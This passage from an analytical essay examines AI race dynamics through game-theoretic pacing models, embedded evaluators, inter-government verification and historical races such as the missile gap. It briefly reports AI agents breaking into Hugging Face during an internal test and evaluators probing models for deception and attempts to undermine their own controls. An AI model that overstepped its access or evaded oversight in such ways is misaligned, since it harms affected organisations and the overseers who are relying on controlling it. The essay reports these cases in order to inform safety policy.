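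The cutoff is higher for a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows, so by slowing, the leader gives up all the growth that its own extra speed would bring, which is (1 − g)α, or 1.0. If the effective hazard is above 1.0, the leader would rather spend some time on the safety line than race, even against a rival that never slows down, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1.0, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.

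In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts on the safety line with a small lead. The first two values in this table are theirs, and the third follows from their formulas. All are per unit of the leader's initial profits.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both firms race | 0.3448 |
| The leader slows until its rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
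| The leader slows until its rival catches up, then both pace | 0.3699 |

The leader loses about 1.5 percent if it slows down and its rival does not, and gains about 7 percent if both slow down. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join, provided it can see the rival's choice immediately and go back to racing.

The leader loses its lead in the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, because the laggard races until it has caught up and both firms pace only after that. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing could give developers more time for safety while the United States keeps its lead. That might be possible under a different agreement, but in this equilibrium the laggard has no reason to slow down while it is behind.

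A slowdown also has to start early, because existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance beyond the safety line, and two equal firms start racing from that line. By the time their profits have grown about 13 percent, they are so far past the line that they would rather keep racing than wait for safety research. Companies that postpone an agreement until the danger is obvious may no longer want one.

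Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing is also easier to sustain when firms are patient, since the worst dangers of a race come later. But under some conditions, two firms can cooperate by taking turns at risky development and earn more than they would from pacing.

The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

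### How long can cheating stay hidden?

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's speed. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a new system stays inside the firm for a fixed time before release, and the rival learns about it only at release. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can race throughout that period. The rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then it can't close the gap.

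If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the agreement fails even if hidden advances come to light very quickly, because racing is still the better choice. At or above the upper cutoff, the agreement can hold however long advances stay hidden. Between the two cutoffs, it holds only if hidden advances come to light soon enough.

The table applies their formula to the running example, with a constant hazard beyond the safety line. The units of time are arbitrary, so the last column gives a better sense of scale. It compares the profits of a cheat that has raced in secret for the whole lag with what it would earn if its rival were equally advanced.

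| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Extra profit from the cheat's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | No limit |

When the hazard is only a little above 0.5, the rival has to discover cheating almost at once for a slowdown to hold. Detection can be slower when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating also raises the cheater's own risk of disaster.

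A short lag makes pacing possible but is not enough to start it. Whatever the lag, it is also an equilibrium for all the companies to race, so companies already racing will not necessarily stop just because they can see each other's progress sooner. They also need a reason to expect the others to slow down.

The model probably understates the harm hidden progress can do, because it assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have caught this. Companies also use unreleased models for research, so a secret lead can help a company get further ahead.

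Outsiders currently wait months for some important information. On November 5, the evaluation organisation METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The public learned this 16 weeks after July 15. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles in about that time.

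### A rival that may never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months before the pacing model, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but cannot start again. The danger in their model comes only from going further, so it ends when both firms stop.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they do not need an agreement to stop. At some point the danger of going further outweighs the gain, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The two firms can still go further than a monopolist would, because they are competing, but not beyond that point.

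Until its rival learns that it has stopped, the firm that stops first earns less as the rival pulls ahead, and it still faces the danger of a disaster. If the news takes too long to arrive, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and in this model racing forever makes a disaster certain.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1 and a race causes disasters at a rate of 1. If the unit of time is a year, a race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within the first year. Stopping first is then worthwhile as long as the rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to learn that the firm has stopped. When the danger is this extreme, two firms that are sure the other will act rationally hardly need monitoring.

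The result changes if each firm fears that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Three years | Willing firms stop together, or both firms race forever |
| One year | Both firms race forever |
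| Six months | One firm may stop first and wait for the other to follow |

Faster news about a rival can make a slowdown harder to achieve before making it easier. With a three-year delay, a firm that waited for proof that its rival had stopped would face years of danger, so it does better to stop on the expected date. With a one-year delay, the wait is short enough to be tempting, so each firm waits for the other and neither stops. With a six-month delay, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival would soon follow, though the two may still fail to stop.

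An agreement could remove the temptation to wait for others to stop by setting a date for everyone to stop and a penalty for missing it. This would matter most when monitoring is good enough for firms to wait for one another, but too slow for any of them to stop first.

Monitoring cannot completely replace trust. In the example, even with instant news, a firm will not stop first if it thinks its rival is less than about 5 percent likely to follow. This minimum is low because the assumed danger is high. If a race caused disasters at a rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1, the minimum would be about 13 percent.

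Bessent was describing a rival of this kind when he said that the Chinese would not pause. If he is certain of that, better monitoring of Chinese laboratories will not persuade him to stop first. He would need evidence that China's leaders would slow down if America did. But if he only doubts that they would pause, and thinks the technology is very dangerous, fast monitoring might make a slowdown worth trying.

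Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that continues after everyone has stopped. In that case, a higher level of risk can prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less future profit to lose from a little more danger. This is another reason to slow down before very dangerous systems exist.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can shorten the lag by letting outsiders see its work before it releases anything. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside an AI company. Amodei considers embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks.

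Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It wants evaluators to see that information and publish their conclusions instead.

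METR's October study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how an outside group can assess a lab's progress while the lab keeps some evidence private. A rival would want this kind of information to judge whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to slow down. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence.

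This is like having an inspector tell each competitor whether the others have kept an agreement without revealing who is ahead. But rivals have to trust METR, because they cannot check its conclusions against the redacted evidence. The redactions that protect Anthropic's lead also make it harder to prove that Anthropic has slowed down.

Some critics do not think METR is independent enough for this. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, but Anthropic's promise not to veto reports does not answer his point about authority, because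 METR can publish a warning but still cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model.

This weakness may matter less for detecting a breach. If Anthropic suddenly sent the evaluators away, its rivals would have good reason to suspect it was about to speed up. An evaluator with no power to punish can still shorten the monitoring lag, as long as someone else can respond.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the company has not kept that promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

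- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
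- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

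OpenAI's rules on what Apollo can publish are stricter than Anthropic's in one important way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

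These projects could show that a model is dangerous, but they would probably not expose a broken promise to slow down. The evaluators are studying alignment and safeguards, not how fast OpenAI's capabilities are growing. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, so it would not cover a second, secret run. The company could also speed up after the evaluators left. To enforce a slowdown, evaluators would need continuous access to records of every large training run and the computing power it uses, and employees would have to be free to report anything missing.

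One organisation could, in principle, monitor several competitors at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. With permanent access, METR could warn everyone when one company pulled ahead, without ranking the others. But this exercise covered only four weeks, and METR published the report two months after it ended, which would give a company that cheated time to build a considerable lead.

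### Checks between governments

Evaluators chosen by American companies have no access to Chinese laboratories and will not reassure the Chinese government. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments could still reach an agreement if each had enough evidence that the other was also holding back. Wagman, who led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks governments with opposed values can cooperate against a shared danger.

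Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when those signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Her examples of warning signs include AI doing much more of its own research, models getting better at manipulating tests, rapid progress toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and an unusual rise in computing power used.

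Foreign governments could see some of these signs more easily than others. A large new data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders have little evidence of how much research AI does inside a laboratory. Computing power is also an imperfect sign because, according to Kaplan, better methods now account for most of the growth in what models can do. Governments would therefore need inspectors, spies or whistleblowers to detect AI speeding up its own development, which may be the change that matters most.

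Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and penalised heavily enough, that both governments choose to comply. A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection. If a government gains 1 by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheats, any penalty above 2 is enough. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 10. The Soviet Union violated a treaty for years with its secret biological weapons programme, so negotiators should not assume that spies will find a hidden AI project quickly.

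Better inspections will not help if one government sees little danger. In practice, the outcome in the pacing model depends on the hazard that each side believes it faces. If Trump thinks the hazard is below the lower cutoff, he would prefer a race even if he could see everything in China's laboratories. He might also dismiss the warning signs. An agreement on warning signs would need to specify who decides that one has appeared and whether either government can overrule that decision.

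### Threatening sabotage

A government that discovers a secret AI project could try to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose deterring any country's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Fudenberg and Koh cite this proposal and a 2026 plan from the AI Futures Project as outlines of how the United States and China might sustain cooperation by threatening each other's data centres.

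The threat of sabotage could be stronger than the threat in the lag model, where a competitor that discovers cheating can only start racing too. The competitor's new systems take another full lag to reach the market, and the cheat keeps its lead. Sabotage could destroy some of that lead before the cheat benefits from it.

Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to a country, racing while its rival holds back is worth 4 if nobody interferes, and being sabotaged is worth 1. If q is the chance that the rival detects the project and successfully sabotages it, racing is worth 4 − 3q on average, so restraint is better whenever q is above one third. The threat of sabotage could therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is not enough.

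The threat of sabotage is weaker when the rival can misread the evidence. If a country that keeps its promise still faces a 30 percent chance of being sabotaged by mistake, restraint is worth only 2.4, and the rival must have a better than 53 percent chance of stopping a real secret project to deter one. A bigger prize also makes secret racing harder to deter. If racing alone were worth 10 and the rival made no mistakes, the rival would have to stop more than 78 percent of secret projects. The threat is therefore least reliable against a government that expects to dominate the world if it succeeds.

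Pacing makes mistakes more likely than a moratorium does because it allows development to continue. Any large training run would violate a moratorium, but under pacing a government would have to distinguish permitted progress from a bid for dominance, perhaps within weeks and with little evidence. A wrong guess could lead to the kind of mistaken attack Mueller warns about.

The opposite problem, as Rendall and colleagues admit, is that a nuclear power may not believe the threat, because its rival may not take superintelligence seriously enough to attack. A cyberattack would be easier to order than a missile strike, but it might only delay a project. If the threat failed, the government that made it would have to choose between accepting defeat and risking a wider war.

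Sabotage also does nothing about competition within a country. Anthropic cannot lawfully attack OpenAI's data centres to enforce a slowdown, so a slowdown among American companies would still require evaluators and penalties. The threat of sabotage would not deter a careless company with no ambition to dominate anyone, unless the two governments treated a dangerous accident as a reason to attack.

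A government that expects sabotage has good reason to disperse its data centres and hide its best models, so that bombing or hacking one site would do less damage. But this would also make it harder for a rival to check whether the government was keeping an agreement. The rival would have to accept longer delays in monitoring or act on weaker evidence.

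## Past races in which the leader was misjudged

Twice in twenty years, the United States rushed to build a weapon because it feared, on weak evidence, that an enemy was ahead. Both times the enemy was far behind. The United States raced Nazi Germany to build the atomic bomb, and later the Soviet Union to build the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another.

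### The race against a German bomb

There were good reasons to fear a German bomb. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and they later quickly repaired a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a reactor ingredient, as HistoryNet notes. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Franklin Roosevelt to support atomic research.

The fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, wrote that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on America in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. His warning also helped his own push to speed up the American project.

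Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but he misjudged what they would do. The essay *Are you really in a race?* says that Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, the month of his memo. Its planners expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. They also thought that nobody else was likely to succeed. TIME reported that Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the American investigation of the German project, later told the Senate that the Germans had believed the Allies were even further from a bomb than Germany was. Each side was wrong about who was ahead, and from 1942 only the Americans were racing.

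The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while any doubts remained. That November, Goudsmit's team studied captured papers, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories.

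Groves had difficulty ruling out a German bomb, because finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search is very good. Suppose he began with a 50 percent estimate that Germany had a large bomb project, and his agents had an 80 percent chance of detecting one. If they found nothing, his estimate should fall to about 17 percent. To get it below 1 percent, he would need agents with about a 99 percent chance of detecting a project. A general who cannot tolerate even a small chance of an enemy bomb will therefore keep racing almost until the enemy surrenders.

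Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, left in December 1944, before Germany surrendered, because the possibility of a German bomb had been his only reason for being there. According to Wellerstein, nobody else left. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls several reasons his colleagues gave for staying. Some wanted to find out whether their calculations were correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were happy to let other people decide how to use what they built.

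The government had also found other uses for the bomb. Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme, became the target. Forty years later, Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. If this one man's recollection is accurate, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival before he had ruled out a German bomb.

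The fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere outlasted the German threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and others remained worried until after the test in July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so the United States did not need to take any remaining risk to beat Hitler. *Are you really in a race?* lists the same fear among Germany's reasons for holding back, since its leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, could not guarantee that the atmosphere was safe. The shortage of time and materials would probably have been enough to hold Germany back without this fear.

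In 1947 Einstein told Newsweek that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb", as Silver reports. Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a remark to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945. Einstein was a little easier on himself in 1954. He told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter to Roosevelt was his "one great mistake", but that the danger of a German bomb gave him "some justification", according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Einstein and the bomb*. That seems fair, since in 1939 he could not have known what Germany would decide three years later. The people who carried on in 1945 had less excuse because they had much better information.

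*Are you really in a race?* suggests that this mistaken race brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the United States would have found such a costly project hard to justify in peacetime. Nobody can test that guess, but the project did help a real rival. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say spying on the Americans probably saved it a year or two.

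### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced the first successful ICBM test in August 1957. In November an American National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the views of the government's intelligence agencies, projected that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. With that many missiles, they might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent the United States from retaliating. Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap.

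No solid evidence supported the figure of 500 Soviet missiles. The journalist Fred Kaplan traces its origin in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA study, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted that the Soviets would have 500 long-range bombers. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories were not building them, the Air Force used the same number for missiles instead.

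Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He bluffed because he was weak. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali explains that Khrushchev feared an American attack but wanted to spend less on the armed forces and more on consumer goods.

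| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| November 1957, for the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed | 500 |
| February 1960, Air Force, for mid-1961 | 200 on launchers |
| February 1960, CIA, for mid-1961 | 140 on launchers |
| February 1960, Army and Navy, for mid-1961 | 50 |
| September 1961, Air Force, for mid-1961 | about 50 on launchers |
| September 1961, joint estimate of current strength | 10 to 25 launchers |
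| Number that historians now give for 1961 | 4 |

The Air Force stood to receive more money for missiles if the Soviets had many of them, and it gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. But even the Army and Navy's estimate was more than ten times too high, so self-interest does not explain the whole error. Until January 1960, officials also estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they probably would, which contributed to the error. Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort is likewise based on what China could do rather than what it probably will do.

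People also fitted new evidence to what they already believed. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the American missile maker Convair, argued that this was too few for a country about to deploy 100 ICBMs, so the CIA must have missed some. Over the following months, CIA analysts also reasoned that there had been too few tests, but they concluded that the Soviets were not about to deploy 100 missiles. President Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he could not use them to answer his critics without revealing the secret flights.

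Satellites settled the question. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" in their estimate of Soviet missile strength. The United States then had about 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 4, and according to the CIA study, the United States had probably been ahead since 1959.

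After the United States discovered that it was ahead, it kept building missiles for fear of losing its lead. By 1965 it had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs, nearly all of them after this discovery. President John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, asked his defence secretary why the country needed so many. According to Naftali, the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a Soviet programme that might put the United States behind four years later.

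Announcing the truth may also have made the rivalry more dangerous. In October 1961 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, because Khrushchev could no longer rely on his bluff and tried to frighten the Americans in other ways. Other causes of the crisis included American hostility to Cuba. Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, and Naftali finds it odd that nobody seems to have suggested using it. With a private message, Kennedy might have avoided humiliating Khrushchev while letting him know that the bluff had failed.

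Countries have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy, and did so for much longer than the missile gap scare had lasted. He had a reputation to defend, since he was one of the strategists who had warned in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, but his argument is still a useful check against considering only the false alarms.

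### Sputnik

In the race to launch a satellite, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a programme, but Eisenhower thought the Soviets were further behind than they were and did not hurry. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on October 4, 1957, he gave priority to the delayed American programme. A launch failed in December, and the first American satellite went up in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

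The space race was close, and everyone could see who was winning. It also became very expensive, with the United States spending more than 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once.

Sputnik gave Americans accurate information about Soviet satellites but led them to overestimate Soviet missiles. The Soviet ICBM of that time was powerful enough to reach orbit, but it needed such a large launch site that it made a poor weapon, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location. An achievement in one area can therefore cause rivals to overestimate a country in another. Rivals could make a similar mistake when an AI company publishes a spectacular mathematical proof, because the proof shows what the company's best model can do but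 gives little evidence of what the model costs to run or how well it does other work.

### What the race model explains

Emery-Xu and colleagues use these races to illustrate their finding that public knowledge leads rivals to race less when they are far apart and more when they are close.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
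| Capabilities are public | Space race: high risk | States without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race is the best example, at least for explaining why the United States hurried, but it is weaker evidence about the dangers of racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it was probably less risky than many other technology races, and the accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon.

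South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without causing any rival to speed up, which supports the idea that secrecy can prevent a reaction. But the table lists South Africa under small gaps, even though the superpowers that opposed its programme were far ahead and no close competitor was trying to build a bomb first.

In the missile case, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Americans took risks because they thought they were behind, and that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The first claim is convincing, but the second is harder to accept because the Americans kept building after they learned they were not behind. Their model also leaves out deception. Competitors in the model may not know how strong a rival is, but they know the correct range of possibilities. American officials started from a range that Soviet boasts and their own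 Air Force had distorted. After 1959 both countries had ICBMs, so this was mostly a build-up of an existing weapon.

The US government spent more on the atomic bomb, reaching 0.4 percent of GDP by 1944, and gave less weight to safety. The model's explanation is that decisiveness had risen by 1942. But the United States had also just entered the war, and fear of Germany was at its height, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from decisiveness. The model also cannot explain the last few months, because in theory a competitor whose only rival has dropped out has no reason to cut corners.

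### What is different about AI

An error as large as the missile gap is less likely for AI models already on sale, because anyone can test a Chinese model the day it comes out, whereas Americans could not inspect a Soviet missile. The uncertainty is about unreleased models and secret government projects, and satellites reveal less about these than they did about missiles. In the Groves example, if agents had a 30 percent chance of detecting a secret project and found nothing, a 50 percent suspicion that one existed would fall only to 41 percent.

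Even clear evidence that China was not racing might not end the AI race, because private companies are doing most of the work and earning money from it. The government was the atomic bomb's only customer and could have closed the project if it changed its mind. AI companies would still have their customers and would still be competing with one another. Companies may also gain from exaggerating a foreign threat, as Convair and the Air Force could. Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a possible example.

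The mixture of commercial and military work also makes agreements harder to verify. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often the same. To verify that a country was not building military AI, inspectors would need access to both its military and its business secrets.

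A lead in software is also easier to steal. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb, and nobody could have stolen America's lead of 36 missiles overnight. A stolen AI model is already built, so a government's correct judgment of who is ahead in AI could be out of date a week later.

The most important difference between ICBMs and AI may be that an ICBM, apart from accidents, does its damage when someone fires it. The missiles that the United States built by mistake were expensive and alarmed the Soviets, but they could sit in their silos for decades. Biological weapons are a closer match for AI because an accident while making them can kill people who have no part in the race, as happened when anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents likewise happened during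 a test.

This weakens the argument that a country unsure of its rival should race to be safe. An unnecessary build-up may be an acceptable precaution if the only danger is a rival's weapons. But when building the technology is itself dangerous, a country that races against an imaginary rival creates a threat that would not otherwise have existed. The atomic scientists faced a small version of this choice with their first test. AI developers face it with every more capable system, and they lack the reassuring calculations that the atomic scientists had.

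### Is it an arms race at all?

Some scholars think the phrase "arms race" leads people to misunderstand AI. Kreps, who expects AGI to help governments avoid crises, calls it "cognitive infrastructure" and not merely a weapon. On this view, a rival's progress is not automatically a threat the way a new missile would be.

The label also implies a single contest with a single leader. The introduction to the RAND collection cites an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that distinguishes five races between the United States and China. If there are several races, there may be no single leader. The United States can lead in the best models while China leads in putting AI to use. A government that treats these as one race could see a gap where there is none, or miss a real one.

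Grace objects that the label "arms race" directs attention to the enemy's weapon and away from one's own. She compares the AI race to cities hauling in wooden horses, except that this time we are fairly confident there are agents of some sort inside and not at all confident that they are loyal. In that case, a bigger horse in the city next door is a poor reason to bring one in.

These critics have not shown that military competition over AI is imaginary. The Pentagon has a strategy for winning it, and the United States restricts China's access to chips partly to win it. The formal models don't depend on the word "arms" either, since they cover any race in which competitors can move faster by taking less care. The label misleads most when it suggests matching the other side, which was the remedy in the missile age. A country with enough missiles can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate,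 but an AI system that its makers cannot control offers no such protection, however many such systems the rival has.

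## Agreements made before the winners were known, and agreements made after

Misjudging a rival can speed up a race, but people who favour an early agreement hope that not knowing who will win will help negotiators. Four cases test that hope. In 1899 governments banned bombing from the air before anyone knew what aircraft could do. In 1922 they limited battleships, which everyone could count. In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, on conditions, while no other country had one. In 1972 governments renounced biological weapons with no way to check on one another.

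### The ban on bombs from balloons

Russia called the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899 to halt the growth of armies, navies and weapons. The great powers rejected Russia's proposals to freeze military budgets and restrict new guns and explosives. But they accepted a ban on dropping projectiles from balloons, and the full conference passed it without debate.

Bombing from balloons hardly worked at the time. In 1849 the Austrians had sent about 200 small balloons carrying bombs towards besieged Venice, and by most accounts the wind blew them back over the Austrian lines. No army had bombed anyone from a balloon since.

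Russia wanted a permanent ban. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, objected that the delegates had no experience of the weapon they proposed to ban forever. He argued that an unsteerable balloon would drop its bombs on soldiers and civilians alike, with no military benefit, but a steerable airship might strike at the decisive point of a battle and so limit the destruction elsewhere. He proposed a five-year ban. Britain and France also opposed a permanent one. The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years, then gave way to make the vote unanimous.

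The promise also applied only in wars between parties to the ban, and it lapsed if a country outside the ban joined either side, according to the text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*.

The five-year limit fits poorly with the veil argument. Brennan and Buchanan expected a long-lasting rule to be easier to accept, but the delegates' ignorance led them to prefer a short one. They gave up the weapon only for as long as they expected it to be useless, and kept the right to use it once they knew more. Since they gave up almost nothing, their agreement is weak evidence of what a government might sacrifice because of its ignorance.

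The same conference discussed submarines, which were also new and unproven. Britain and Germany would have accepted a ban if everyone else did. France, the Netherlands and several other countries with weaker navies refused, because they saw submarines as a cheap defence against large fleets. Nobody knew how well submarines would work, but the delegates could guess whether their own countries would benefit.

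The balloon ban expired in 1905. When Belgium proposed to renew it at the second Hague conference in 1907, aircraft looked much more useful. France had tested bombing from the air, and a German Zeppelin had carried 11 people 67 miles in a little over two hours.

| Great power | Aircraft in 1907 | Response to the new declaration |
|---|---|---|
| France | Military airships in service | Did not join |
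| Germany | Three types of airship | Did not join |
| Italy | An airship built in 1905, a larger one under way | Did not join |
| Russia | Air service under reconstruction | Did not join |
| Japan | Very few | Did not join |
| Austria-Hungary | Mostly experiments | Signed but never ratified |
| Britain | One small, unsuccessful airship | Ratified |
| United States | Army balloons, and the Wright brothers' private aeroplane | Ratified |

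Louis Renault, a French delegate, argued that governments could not give up in advance the right to profit from new discoveries. In a committee vote that August, 30 countries supported Belgium, five opposed it and nine abstained, according to the United Press Association's newspaper report *The Peace Convention*. Germany's support was conditional on everyone else agreeing, and France and Russia voted against.

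The countries with the best aircraft stayed out, as we would expect once countries knew who was ahead. But the flights that revealed the leaders also showed that the weapon worked, so it is hard to tell whether these countries stayed out because they were ahead or because aircraft had proved useful. Britain's vote for the ban helps a little to separate the two explanations. Its own airship had failed, and foreign airships might one day fly over the navy that protected it, so it had good reason to favour banning a weapon that was becoming dangerous. Whether the growing value of aircraft gave a government reason to support or oppose the ban therefore depended on how many it had. Japan is an exception, since it had little air power and still did not join.

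lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that the 1907 declaration is formally still in force, because it was to last until a third peace conference, which never met. It did not protect cities in the First World War, because France, Germany and Russia were not parties and the declaration did not apply to wars that included them.

### Battleships that everyone could count

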